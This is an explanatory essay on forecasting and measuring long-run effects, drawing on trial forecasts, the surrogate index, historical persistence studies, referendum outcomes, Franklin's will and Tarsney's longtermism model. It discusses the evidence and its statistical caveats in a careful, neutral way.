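In a proposal on Manifund, Bernard planned to do something similar for seven trials at once. He chose trials that had published results only from about their second year but would soon produce results from 5 to 10 years after they began. Predicting a ten-year result from two-year data is roughly an eight-year forecast, but Bernard could score it within months.

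*Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024) reports the results of 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects, made by 511 participants. The participants were experienced forecasters with good records on public forecasting websites, academics, and members of the public. The experienced forecasters and the academics both did better than the public, but neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Bernard and his co-author also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting or extra details about the programme or the place, but found no evidence that any of this helped.

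The experienced forecasters did better than the academics on Bernard's main measure, a logarithmic score that takes account of the whole range of effects a person considers likely. There was no significant difference in the accuracy of their central estimates. For example, suppose two people both expect an effect of 0.15, one with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other with 0.15, and the true effect is 0.05. Their central estimates are equally wrong, but the second person gave about twice as much probability to results close to the truth. All the groups in the study were overconfident, but the experienced forecasters were less so. They judged their own uncertainty better, but apparently did not know more about what the programmes would do.

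The number of forecasters was also small. Bernard wanted 30 and thought he had a 75% chance of recruiting them if he had the money. He fell short and later described himself as significantly overconfident. He paid them $1,100 in total, enough for about 11 people at the planned rate of about $100 each. Each made many forecasts, and Bernard considers the sample large enough to show a difference from the academics, but another dozen people might do better or worse.

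He calls these real long-run forecasts because the participants couldn't know what had happened in the trials after the second year, although they did know what had happened in the world. Someone who predicts in 2023 how a grant made in 2013 affected a family's income already knows whether the country had a war, a famine or a boom in the meantime. That knowledge can help them predict the grant's effect if the event changed the treatment and control groups differently, as a war would if it destroyed workshops that families had bought with their grants. Casey's experts had the same advantage, since they made their forecasts after the Ebola epidemic. Both studies probably make long-run effects look easier to predict than they would have been at the start.

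### Predicting late results from early ones

Economists use a statistical method called the *surrogate index* to predict a trial's late results. It requires a second set of data, on people outside the trial whose early and late outcomes are both known. The method has three steps.

1. In the second data set, fit a model that predicts the late outcome, Y, from the early outcomes, S. Call its prediction h(S).
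2. Use the model to predict a late outcome for everyone in the trial from his or her early outcomes.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the comparison group from the average prediction in the group that got the programme:

predicted effect = average of h(S) with the programme − average of h(S) without it.

Suppose a scheme pays families to keep their daughters in school, and after two years the girls in the scheme have had half a year more schooling than girls outside it. If older survey data show that women with an extra year of schooling earn 8% more at age 30, the predicted effect of the scheme on earnings at 30 is 4%.

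The method assumes that the programme changes the late outcome only through the early outcomes researchers have measured. If the payments also improved the girls' diet, and healthier women earn more, the prediction will leave out that benefit unless the early data reflect it. The method also assumes that early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. If a year of schooling raised earnings more for the women in the survey than it will for girls growing up now, the prediction will be too high.

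The first assumption fails for any intervention that keeps acting after the early measurements. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran et al., 2024) gives the example of a medicine that people take regularly. Laws and institutions also keep acting, because they have new effects on people every year.

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the surrogate index on nine long trials in poor countries. They predicted each trial's late effects from its early data and compared the predictions with the effects measured later. Every version of the method they tried underestimated the effects on average. They suspect that the models' predictions for individuals are too close to the average. If so, the two groups in a trial will look more alike than they turn out to be,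 and a beneficial programme will look less beneficial than it is.

Bernard measured the bias again in his later analysis of eight trials for Rethink Priorities. The predictions were too low by 0.047 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.027, a small bias that could be due to chance. After he corrected for it, the remaining errors had a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with about 0.23 for the measured effects. These figures suggest that the corrected predictions had roughly a third of the squared error someone would get by always predicting the average effect. The method therefore has some skill over these periods, although nobody could have made the correction before the late results came in.

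Bernard mainly wanted to know how quickly errors grow as forecasts look further ahead. He compared predictions of the same result over different time horizons and found that the squared error rose by 0.0009 for each additional year ahead, with a standard error of 0.0011. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth.

The results are also compatible with error growing quickly as forecasts look further ahead. Someone who always predicted the average effect would have a squared error of 0.054, the variance of the measured effects. At Bernard's central estimate, looking 20 years further ahead adds 0.018 to the squared error, a third of that variance, and the method would still be useful. At the top of the interval, it adds 0.062, which would make the method worse than always predicting the average. Any projection of this slope into later centuries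 is subject to the same uncertainty.

When Bernard also compared predictions of different results, the estimate was three times as high, at 0.0026 a year. This figure deserves less weight because he assumed that a forecast zero years ahead has no error and made the line start at zero, which forces it to slope upwards even if errors don't grow. If the squared error were 0.018 at every distance from 1 to 12 years, for instance, a line through zero would still rise by about 0.002 a year.

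The analysis also has little data on long-run effects. The eight trials tested cash grants and payments to families in Colombia, Kenya, Mexico, Sri Lanka and Uganda; a scheme to lift very poor households out of poverty in India; psychotherapy in Pakistan; and deworming in Kenya. Six lasted between 5 and 9 years, and the Colombian one lasted 12. All the evidence on periods longer than 12 years comes from the deworming trial, which lasted 20.

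### Optimism about interventions

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research results. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, whereas the surrogate index tends to underestimate them. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Bernard recruited his academics through the same platform, so the two sets of forecasts may overlap.

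Forecasts that are too high can still be informative. If three programmes have effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and forecasters predict 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, a donor choosing among the three will still pick the best one. But if a completed trial has measured an effect of 0.20 for a fourth programme, she will wrongly prefer the third, because its forecast is 0.30. Longtermists make this kind of comparison when they weigh the forecast effects of their work against the measured results of a health charity.

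Expertise does little to reduce the optimism. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but specialists were no more accurate about their own field than academics from other fields. Forecasters who felt more confident were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports a similar result for nudges, which are small changes, such as a new default option on a form, meant to steer people's choices. More experienced behavioural scientists were less biased, but even the most experienced overestimated how well nudges work, and their bias was larger than the difference in bias between them and novices.

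Some people seem to have a talent for predicting what an intervention will do. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others. In an earlier study, DellaVigna and Pope used measures such as effort and demonstrated ability to select a group of non-experts, who then beat the experts on new questions. A track record on similar questions is apparently a better reason to trust a forecaster than a career in the subject.

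Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, looked at what happens when experts learn that a programme didn't work in a pilot study. In the programme, politicians in north-western Pakistan recorded phone messages for their constituents, who could answer a question by pressing keys. Some constituents later got a second call about what the politician had done in response. The trial tested whether the calls changed people's opinions of the politician and the government, or made them more likely to hold him to account. The calls did neither, in the pilot or in the full trial.

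The 280 forecasters, who were academics, graduate students and policy researchers, predicted effects of between 0.05 and 0.10 on the various measures. The actual effects were between −0.02 and 0.02. Even forecasters who had seen the pilot's results overestimated the effects. The forecasters might have done better with a crude base rate, since about half of the trials that economists publish find no significant effect.

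Participants also estimated what share of the people who picked up the phone would answer the question. Ahrenshop and colleagues randomly varied whether they did this before or after learning that the pilot had found nothing. Among those who said they were unfamiliar with research on technology in government, the average estimate was 56% without the news and 40% with it. Among those who said they were familiar with it, the average was 53% in both cases. The true figure was 24%, so the news made the unfamiliar group's average estimate more accurate.

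The overestimated effects are more solid evidence than the split between experts and others. Ahrenshop and colleagues lean towards the view that experts are stubborn, but an expert might reasonably have thought that nobody would pay for a full trial after a failed pilot without first improving the programme. The people who had seen the pilot's results had also answered other questions first, so the news may not be the only reason their forecasts differed. And when participants estimated how many people would pick up the phone at all, experts and others reacted to the news in much the same way.

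The Pakistani results also show how hard it is to forecast the sign of an effect that is close to zero. The average forecast was positive on all six measures, but only three of the measured effects were positive. Two were negative and one was zero, and none was large enough to matter.

### From villages to the far future

Longtermists have good reason to apply the finding about optimism to their own projects. The people who estimate the value of work on the far future are often those who do it or fund it, and they are mostly confident specialists. Nothing in these studies suggests that they are less prone to overestimate effects than economists are, and economists at least get to see the results. Rethink Priorities could correct the bias in the surrogate index only because researchers had measured the late effects. Effects in 2300 can't be measured yet, so nobody can tell whether the estimates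 are 20% too high or a hundred times too high.

The more encouraging results are harder to apply to other cases. Researchers are more likely to run a long follow-up of a trial if the early effects were large and they expect the late ones to be large too. Bernard acknowledges that this may make late effects look more predictable than they usually are, though he says the bias could run either way. The programmes in the surrogate test were also all of familiar kinds. Even with a trial of what a cash grant did in Uganda in one decade, a donor has to guess what the same grant would do in the next, when prices, schools and jobs will be different.

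Most trials also measure effects only on the people or villages in them. If traders moved to GoBifo villages from villages nearby, some of the programme's economic benefit came at other people's expense, and comparing villages with and without the programme would overstate its total benefit. A similar comparison would understate the benefit of deworming, because treated children infect fewer of their neighbours. Researchers can sometimes measure these spillovers over a few years and a few miles, but over centuries they may make up most of an action's effects.

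Bernard combined different outcomes by counting an effect as positive if it was good for society, such as higher income or better health. This is sensible for a trial, but it means the forecasters only had to predict changes in things already known to be good, not whether the programme's overall effect was good or bad.

The surrogate index lacks the data it needs for work on existential risk. A donor who pays to train specialists in pandemic prevention can count how many of them work in the field five years later. To estimate from that count how the training changed the chance of human extinction, she would need records from other civilisations showing how the number of such specialists affected each civilisation's survival. Instead, she has to rely on a theory of how pandemics start and how specialists stop them, and no trial has tested the whole theory.

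Longtermist work also aims to bring about a lasting state, while the trials mostly track benefits that fade, or might fade, within a lifetime. GoBifo lost a third of its effect on infrastructure and economic activity in seven years, but that is no reason to expect the benefit of deflecting an asteroid to shrink at the same rate.

Casey and colleagues studied 236 villages in Sierra Leone, so they could average out chance events in any one village. Researchers can't do this for a project that affects the whole world, because they have only one case to observe.

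## Historical evidence on how long effects last

Trials can follow an intervention for about 20 years. Historical cases can cover periods ten or thirty times as long, but the people affected weren't chosen at random, so researchers have to look for comparisons that arose by accident. Economists have collected a great deal of evidence this way on whether the effects of past actions last, but there is much less evidence on whether anyone foresaw those effects.

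### Differences that have lasted for centuries

From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities in Peru and Bolivia made certain districts send a seventh of their working-age men each year to the silver and mercury mines, under a system called the *mita*. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing places on either side of the conscripted area's boundary. According to MIT News, she chose a region where towns on both sides grew the same crops and had the same ethnic composition. If the two sides were alike before 1573, a sudden change at the boundary today is probably an effect of the mita. Dell found that almost two centuries after the system ended, households on the mita side consumed about 25% less, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common.

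In a 2008 study, Nathan Nunn estimated how many people each of 52 present-day African countries had lost to the slave trades, using shipping records and records of enslaved people's ethnic origins. He then compared these losses with income in 2000. Countries that lost more people for their size were poorer. In his main estimates, countries with ten times the losses had incomes about a fifth lower. Nunn argued that earlier poverty doesn't explain this pattern, because slave traders took more people from densely populated and relatively prosperous places.

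*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth 2011) goes back furthest. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns blamed the Jews and murdered them, while other towns left their Jewish communities alone. In the 1920s and 1930s, the towns that had these pogroms saw more violence against Jews, gave the Nazis more votes and deported more of their Jewish residents. Voigtländer and Voth's *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* reports that in November 1938 mobs damaged or destroyed synagogues in 94% of the towns with medieval pogroms, compared with 79% of the others. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

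Voigtländer and Voth treat the pogroms as a sign of how antisemitic a town already was, so their result is evidence that a difference between towns can last six centuries. It isn't evidence that preventing a pogrom in 1349 would have protected a synagogue in 1938. Dell comes closer to measuring the effect of a decision, because Spanish officials drew the boundary and she compares people who lived close to it.

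### How neighbouring places can produce false findings

Many studies of this kind report correlations that seem too strong to be due to chance. Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that the usual calculations overstate the strength of this evidence because neighbouring places resemble each other. If one town in a valley is poor, the next town probably is too, so a hundred towns may provide much less information than a hundred independent cases. Many quantities also change gradually from place to place. Northern and southern Italy differ in hundreds of ways, and any two of these differences will be correlated across Italian towns even if they have no causal connection.

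A later paper with the same title, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), shows how large the problem can be. Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two random values, a "historical" one and a "modern" one. The two values were unrelated, but each was similar in nearby towns, so much so that an average over the 250 towns was only about as precise as one over 12 independent towns. A standard test should find a significant link between unrelated quantities about 5% of the time. Here it found one 38% of the time, and in 8% of cases the link looked as strong as the ones that make such studies famous.

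Conley and Kelly then took a leading result from each of 30 published studies, added controls for geographic patterns, and calculated the uncertainty much more cautiously. The table gives p-values for the three studies above. A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no real link, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Study | Original method | With simple geographic trends | Conley and Kelly's full method |
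|---|---|---|---|
| Dell, mita | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Nunn, slave trades | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Voigtländer and Voth, pogroms | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Only two of the 30 results kept a p-value below 0.05 under the full method. Conley and Kelly think a less cautious calculation is adequate for Nunn's study, but even that gives a p-value of 0.09 once they control for malaria. The size of the effects is also in doubt. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly checked 25 well-known studies for geographic trends, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

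Conley and Kelly stress that this doesn't mean the effects are absent. Their method usually divides the map into only four large blocks, so an estimate has to be more than three times its standard error to count as significant, instead of about twice. Real effects of moderate size will often fail such a test. If none of the 30 links were real, about 15 of the new p-values should be above 0.5. Only five are, so some of the links may be real. The comparison is imperfect, though, because journals published these studies for their strong correlations, and a correlation that was strong by luck will tend to look fairly strong when retested on the same data.

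In *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) object to the German study's handling of the history and point out that its result for the 1928 election depends on a few unusual towns. Of the 16 towns that fit the statistical model worst, 14 are in Bavaria. In the original estimate, towns that had a medieval pogrom had a Nazi vote 1.4 percentage points higher. This fell to 0.3 points when Guinnane and Hoffman used a method that gives less weight to extreme cases. They think lasting regional differences in politics and religion are a better explanation. Those differences would also be a case of persistence, but not of persistent antisemitism in particular towns.

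Voigtländer and Voth reply that leaving out Bavaria hardly changes their results. The estimated effect on attacks on synagogues rises only slightly, from 12 to 14 percentage points, but the effect on the 1928 vote halves. They say that such a change is well within the margin of error, which is a fair defence of the original estimate but also shows how imprecise it was. Another critic, Joseph Francis, used language models to recode their historical sources. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) report that their conclusions hold even with his codings, and that they get nearly the same results by comparing nearby towns with and without pogroms. That comparison partly addresses Kelly's objection, since nearby towns share the same regional trends.

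Even if all these findings are correct, they can't be used to estimate how often effects last, because historians and economists tend to study effects that survived. Someone who wants to explain poverty in the Peruvian highlands will look back for causes and may find the mita. The Spanish issued thousands of other orders in the same period, but hardly anyone studies the ones that made no difference after 1650. A fair estimate requires choosing a set of causes without regard to their outcomes, then tracing their effects forward in time.

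### Cities that grew back after bombing

Studies of wartime bombing come closer to this, because researchers start with the destruction and then see what happened. In 2002 the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied Japanese cities bombed by American aircraft in the Second World War. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* recounts that the cities' populations returned to their prewar trends in only about two decades. Even Hiroshima was back on its earlier path by about 1975. Davis and Weinstein thought that harbours and fertile plains that had attracted people before the war still attracted them afterwards.

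Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, found much the same for the heaviest bombing campaign in history. They used American military records to compare 584 Vietnamese districts. Because the air force chose its targets for reasons that might also affect later development, they relied partly on distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South, where the bombing was most intense. They found no robust harm to consumption, poverty, infrastructure, literacy or population density up to 2002, about thirty years after the bombing. They warn that recovery may be this quick only under certain conditions.

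Other countries recovered less evenly. Bombed cities in West Germany grew back as Japanese cities had, but Broadstreet notes that those in East Germany did not. The United States also bombed Laos during the Vietnam War, and according to *Apocalypse Laos*, this has held back economic growth and the shift out of farming. Unexploded bombs in Laotian fields still kill people and keep land out of use, so the damage continues every year, whereas a destroyed factory can be rebuilt.

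A comparison between districts can also miss an effect on the whole country. If the war made all of Vietnam poorer by the same amount, the heavily bombed districts would look no worse than the rest. Population figures can also recover when new people arrive, but this does not undo the deaths. Hiroshima's inhabitants today are largely different people from those who would have lived there without the bomb. Researchers found only that the differences in the city's size and in the other quantities they measured disappeared.

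### What happens after a close vote

Bombs and plagues are poor models for philanthropy. *How long do policy changes matter*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, examines deliberate choices instead. He collected more than 800 policies put to close referendums in American states since 1900. For every referendum in his chosen states that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, he traced whether the policy, or a version of it, was in force in later years.

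A proposal that gets 50.1% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that gets 49.9%, and bad weather on polling day might have swapped their fates. The narrow losers therefore show roughly what would have happened to the narrow winners if they had lost. This is the same design as Dell's, with a threshold in votes in place of a line on a map. The effect of winning after *t* years is

share of narrow winners in force at *t* − share of narrow losers in force at *t*.

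This difference is 100 percentage points just after the vote. It shrinks quickly at first, mainly because supporters of many defeated proposals try again and succeed. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that municipalities that narrowly rejected a land conservation proposal went on to hold an average of about 0.5 more referendums than those that narrowly approved one. In Freitas-Groff's data, the decline nearly stops after a few decades. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed are in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, a difference of about 40 points.

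Charities and funders have usually assumed much shorter effects. When they estimate the value of passing a law, they often assume it would otherwise have passed about five years later. One report on ballot initiatives used four years, and an assessment of a campaign against pollution from coal plants used 18 months. Freitas-Groff estimates that winning adds at least 100 years to the time a law is in force, on average. This is one of the few cases where people wrote down how long they expected an effect to last and someone later measured it. Their estimates were too low by a factor of about twenty, though some of them were probably being deliberately cautious.

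Part of Freitas-Groff's figure is extrapolated. If the difference falls from 100 points to about 50 over the first few decades and then to 40 by the end of the century, it adds up to between 50 and 60 extra years in the first hundred. The remaining 40 or 50 years must come after the data end. The data also get thinner towards the end, since only votes held before the mid-1920s are a century old. If the difference shrank by the same proportion each century, 40 points after one century would become 16 after two. Freitas-Groff expects it to be considerably larger, because the decline is slow in the later decades.

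For someone deciding whether to pay for a campaign, the chance of changing the result matters as much as how long the effect lasts. If a win adds 100 years in force, a donation that raises a proposal's chance of passing by two percentage points adds an expected two years. If a win adds only five years, the same donation adds about five weeks. Campaigners who put a neglected idea on the ballot can have a larger effect than those who help an existing proposal pass, because an idea that nobody else is promoting may disappear, whereas the proposals that narrowly lost in the study had supporters who could try again. Freitas-Groff puts the effect of a successful campaign at about 60 percentage points instead of 40, though this requires the strong assumption that a win has the same effect at the first attempt as at any later one.

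He thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention. A referendum takes place when interest in the subject is unusually high, and afterwards politicians and voters turn to other things, whether the proposal won or lost. He found no sign that voters come to like a policy once they have it. In line with his explanation, policies persisted less if they affected many people directly or if newspapers had covered them heavily before the campaign. He found no difference in persistence between important and trivial policies, and little difference between subjects. Smaller samples of laws passed by Congress, state legislatures and voters abroad gave a similar pattern. But with taxes and bills in Congress, a weaker version of a failed proposal often passed later, so winning made less difference. In his simulations, persistence at 100 years was about a quarter lower for proposals with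 more than 55% support.

A law can stay in force long after it stops affecting anyone, as rules on horse-drawn cabs might. When Freitas-Groff left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, the difference between winning and losing policies grew, because legislators often repeal obsolete laws. But he measured whether policies were in force, not what they did. A ban on small cages for hens might last 100 years while farmers find other ways to cut costs, or while people stop eating eggs. One reader objected on these grounds that funders may choose a short period to make up for overstating the yearly benefits. Freitas-Groff accepted that the two assumptions are linked, and suggested 50 to 100 years as a reasonable period. He also thinks new technology may often end the effects of such durable policies before politics does.

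His results are some of the best evidence that ordinary people can deliberately make a lasting difference. But a harmful law that passes by a few votes is as likely to be in force a century later as a good one, so voters who back the wrong side can also do lasting harm, and the study doesn't help them tell harmful laws from good ones.

### Attempts to shape the distant future

An effect can last for centuries even when nobody could have predicted its direction. The officials who set up the mita wanted silver, and they kept large landowners out of the conscripted districts to stop them competing with the mines for workers. Dell's evidence suggests that this exclusion did lasting harm, although a well-meaning observer in 1600 might have thought it the one good thing about the system. Outside the mita area, landowners with secure property and political connections got roads built. The former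 mita districts are still less connected to markets and have more subsistence farmers.

People rarely state their aims for the next century or two in enough detail to check. Benjamin Franklin did in a 1789 addition to his will, which left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at 5% interest to young married tradesmen. He calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in 100 years. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works, and he calculated that the remaining £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000 after another 100 years. Both figures come from compounding the interest annually, since 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 131.

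Both funds survived for the full 200 years, but they grew more slowly than he had calculated.

| | Franklin's figure, at the exchange rate of his day | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | about $580,000 | about $390,000 | about $90,000 |
| After 200 years | about $18 million | about $4.5 million | about $2 million |

Two equal gifts with the same rules had grown to very different sums within a century, which suggests that much depended on the people who managed them. Franklin also misjudged how the money would be used. The apprenticeship system declined, few young tradesmen wanted the loans, and Boston's managers put most of the fund into other investments. Franklin had suggested that Philadelphia spend its share in the 1890s on piping in water from a nearby creek, but the city opened its first waterworks in 1801. Much of the money eventually went to technical education,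 which he would probably have liked. He had admitted that he might have "too much flattered" himself "with a vain fancy" in expecting his plans to run without interruption for so long.

The counterfactual is unusually clear for the funds themselves, which would not have existed without the will, but much less clear for the two cities. Boston used its money to found a technical school, which opened in 1908. Philanthropists and city governments were founding similar schools across the country at the time, so Boston might have got one anyway. We also don't know what Franklin's heirs would have done with £2,000 in 1790. His gift probably did some good, but nobody can say how much difference it still made in 1990.

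The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began to sign in 1968, had much larger aims. Its members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Five years earlier, President Kennedy had warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. About seven had it by the end of that decade, and nine had it in 2025. The negotiators had left open whether the treaty would continue beyond its first 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Judged by its stated aims, the treaty has done fairly well at limiting the spread of weapons and badly at disarmament.

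Kennedy's warning was a state forecast, so the gap between it and the outcome doesn't measure the treaty's effect. He may have been too pessimistic, as people often are when they predict dramatic changes. Countries also chose whether to join, and those that most wanted a bomb had good reason not to. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test. Many countries that signed and complied might have gone without nuclear weapons anyway, because they were poor or an ally protected them. In the 1970s South Korea gave up a secret weapons programme under heavy pressure from the United States. The treaty gave American diplomats a rule to appeal to, but they could also threaten to withdraw military support, and we can't observe what South Korea would have done without the treaty.

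Some scholars have even doubted that the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more likely. In 1981 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread would make war less likely, because countries that can destroy each other have to be careful. Most specialists think he was wrong. To settle the question from experience, they would need to know how many nuclear and conventional wars there would have been in a world with 20 nuclear powers.

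## Mathematical models that extend the evidence to centuries

Nobody has followed an effect for a thousand years with a fair comparison, so valuing effects that far ahead requires a model. Tarsney's model concerns how long a difference lasts once someone has made it. Another model, which Webb proposed and Bernard fitted to data from trials, concerns how much weight to give a forecast of the difference.

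### Lasting states and the events that cancel them

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, by Tarsney, compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on work on existential risk, such as research on new pathogens. In 2021 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so the public health money would save about 333 people. Tarsney counts 30 years of healthy life for each, or 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) in total.

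He supposes that the second option raises by *p* the probability that the world will be in a good lasting state a thousand years from now. In his example, the state is that an intelligent civilisation exists somewhere within our reach. After that date, an *exogenous nullifying event* can wipe out the difference the grant made, leaving the world as it would have been without the grant. A negative event, such as a war or a plague, destroys the civilisation that the grant helped to save. A positive event creates a civilisation after humans have died out, for instance because another intelligent species evolves on Earth.

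The expected value of the grant is

p × ∫₀ᵀ v(t) e^(−rt) dt.

Here t is the number of years after the thousand-year mark, and v(t) is how much better a year is in the good state than in the bad one. The rate r is the expected number of nullifying events per year, so e^(−rt) is the probability that none has happened by year t. T is the date after which no civilisation could survive. If r is 0.001, a difference has a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another ten thousand.

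Tarsney deliberately chose a low value for p. He assumed that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for the next thousand years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the hours available. Two trillionths of one percentage point gives p = 2×10⁻¹⁴.

The calculation is simplest if humanity stays on Earth and the value of each year never changes. The integral is very close to v/r. With a round 10¹⁰ QALYs a year, the grant is worth 2×10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁰ / r, or 2×10⁻⁴/r. This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 2×10⁻⁸, which means fewer than one nullifying event every 50 million years on average. Tarsney uses 6 billion QALYs a year and gets a threshold of 1.2×10⁻⁸. He calls this extremely demanding, because the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth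 may by itself be higher. He estimates that the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in 500 million years. Even if nothing nullified the effect before then, the grant would be worth only six times as much as the health programme.

If people settle other stars, the answer changes because v grows over time. The model assumes that they start to spread out from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light around the year 3022, and that each star supports 300 million people on average. The volume they reach grows with the cube of time, so while they are filling the Milky Way, the new settlements add about 28t³ QALYs a year. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so the grant is worth roughly 3.3×10⁻¹²/r⁴, which exceeds 10,000 when r is below about 0.000135. That rate is equivalent to one nullifying event every 7,400 years, or a chance of about 1.3% per century.

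The table converts some of Tarsney's results to QALYs. The figure to beat is 10,000.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Grant's value if humanity stays on Earth | Grant's value if it settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 33,000 |
| 0.00001 | 12 | 330 million |
| 0.000001 | 120 | 470 billion |

The model's results depend almost entirely on r. Tarsney does not try to estimate it, but he is fairly confident that it is below 0.01 and sees no clear reason to rule out values so small that they hardly matter. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knew of was the astronomer Martin Rees's even chance that humanity will not survive the century, which implies a rate of about 0.007 a year. The rate may be just as high for policies. If the gap between Freitas-Groff's narrow winners and narrow losers kept shrinking at the average rate of its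 first century, r would be about 0.009. This fits Tarsney's suggestion that reforms make a less lasting difference than preventing extinction, since people can later undo a reform or pass one that failed.

### What goes into p

p is the change in the chance of survival at the thousand-year mark, so it should already account for anything that could cancel the grant's effect before then. In a 2022 critique of Tarsney's paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that the model addresses persistence only after assuming a thousand years of it. A sceptic who doubts that we can predict our effects ten years ahead has no reason to accept that assumption.

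The objection can matter a great deal. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of extinction over the next decade by some amount, and nullifying events occur at a rate of 1% a year after that. After a thousand years, less than a twenty-thousandth of the reduction would be left, compared with more than a third if the rate were 0.1% a year. Tarsney would reply that his p is far too low in other respects, since early money should achieve more than the average dollar of a thousand-year effort. But the one percentage point he starts from is a guess, and he accepts that someone could argue for less, for example by claiming that the world is too chaotic for us to foresee the results of our actions even over decades.

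Other people's estimates of p are much higher. Tarsney cites one by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by a percentage point, which implies a p of at least 10⁻⁷. At that p, the grant easily beats the health programme, but it may do so even without counting the far future. If seven billion people each have about 40 years left, they would lose 280 billion QALYs in an extinction soon. Multiplying by 10⁻⁷ gives an expected benefit of 28,000 QALYs, more than the health programme's 10,000. Friedman and colleagues make much the same point, though with a total that is ten times too low. At Tarsney's own p, the expected benefit to people alive today is about two days of healthy life.

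Tarsney notes in passing that p could be negative, but assumes that a donor would consider the grant only if she judged p to be positive. Suppose research on pathogens has three chances in 10¹⁴ of preventing extinction and one chance in 10¹⁴ of causing it, perhaps because someone misuses the results. Then p is 2×10⁻¹⁴. If she has the two chances the wrong way round, p is −2×10⁻¹⁴, and every figure in the table becomes an expected harm of the same size. A lower r makes the harm larger. So the model can test whether a difference would last long enough to matter, but it assumes that the donor knows whether her grant will make extinction more or less likely.

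The model also assumes that survival is good. Tarsney considers the possibility that civilisations drift between good and bad conditions, which would make the expected value of keeping one alive close to zero. He doubts this, because the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly, but he thinks it deserves investigation.

### Tiny probabilities

Tarsney says it would be a mistake to settle on a single best guess for r. If someone thinks r is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.000001, then with space settlement the grant is worth about 3 QALYs at the higher value of r and about 470 billion at the lower one. Its expected value is the average of these payoffs, about 235 billion QALYs, so she should choose the grant over the health programme. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that r is low. If she used the average value of r instead, about 0.0005, she would value the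 grant at about 53 QALYs and choose the health programme.

Even a small chance of a low r is enough to favour the grant. Tarsney suggests that anyone should assign a probability of at least one in a thousand to space settlement and, if it happens, at least one in a thousand to an r of 0.000001 or less. Those two guesses alone give the grant 47 times the expected value of the health programme. He concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value.

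He is much less sure that everyone should. Under these guesses, the grant's advantage depends on a one-in-a-million future in which it has two chances in 10¹⁴ of making the difference, or one chance in 50 billion billion overall. Someone who ignores outcomes this unlikely will choose the health programme and almost certainly save a few hundred lives. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the willingness to give up a near-certain benefit for such a tiny chance of an enormous one. Friedman and colleagues compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising an astronomical reward that you can't quite rule out. Nobody has found a generally accepted rule for when to ignore small probabilities.

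The two small numbers, however, are small for different reasons. A million dollars has little chance of saving humanity partly because it is a tiny share of what humanity could spend. That part of the problem shrinks if we ask what all donors together should do, as it does when we ask whether people in general should vote. The one-in-a-million chance of a very stable, star-settling civilisation stays the same however much anyone gives. Someone who thinks that settlement and a low r are each more likely than not largely avoids this second problem, but someone who gives each of them one chance in a thousand has to decide whether to act on such small probabilities.

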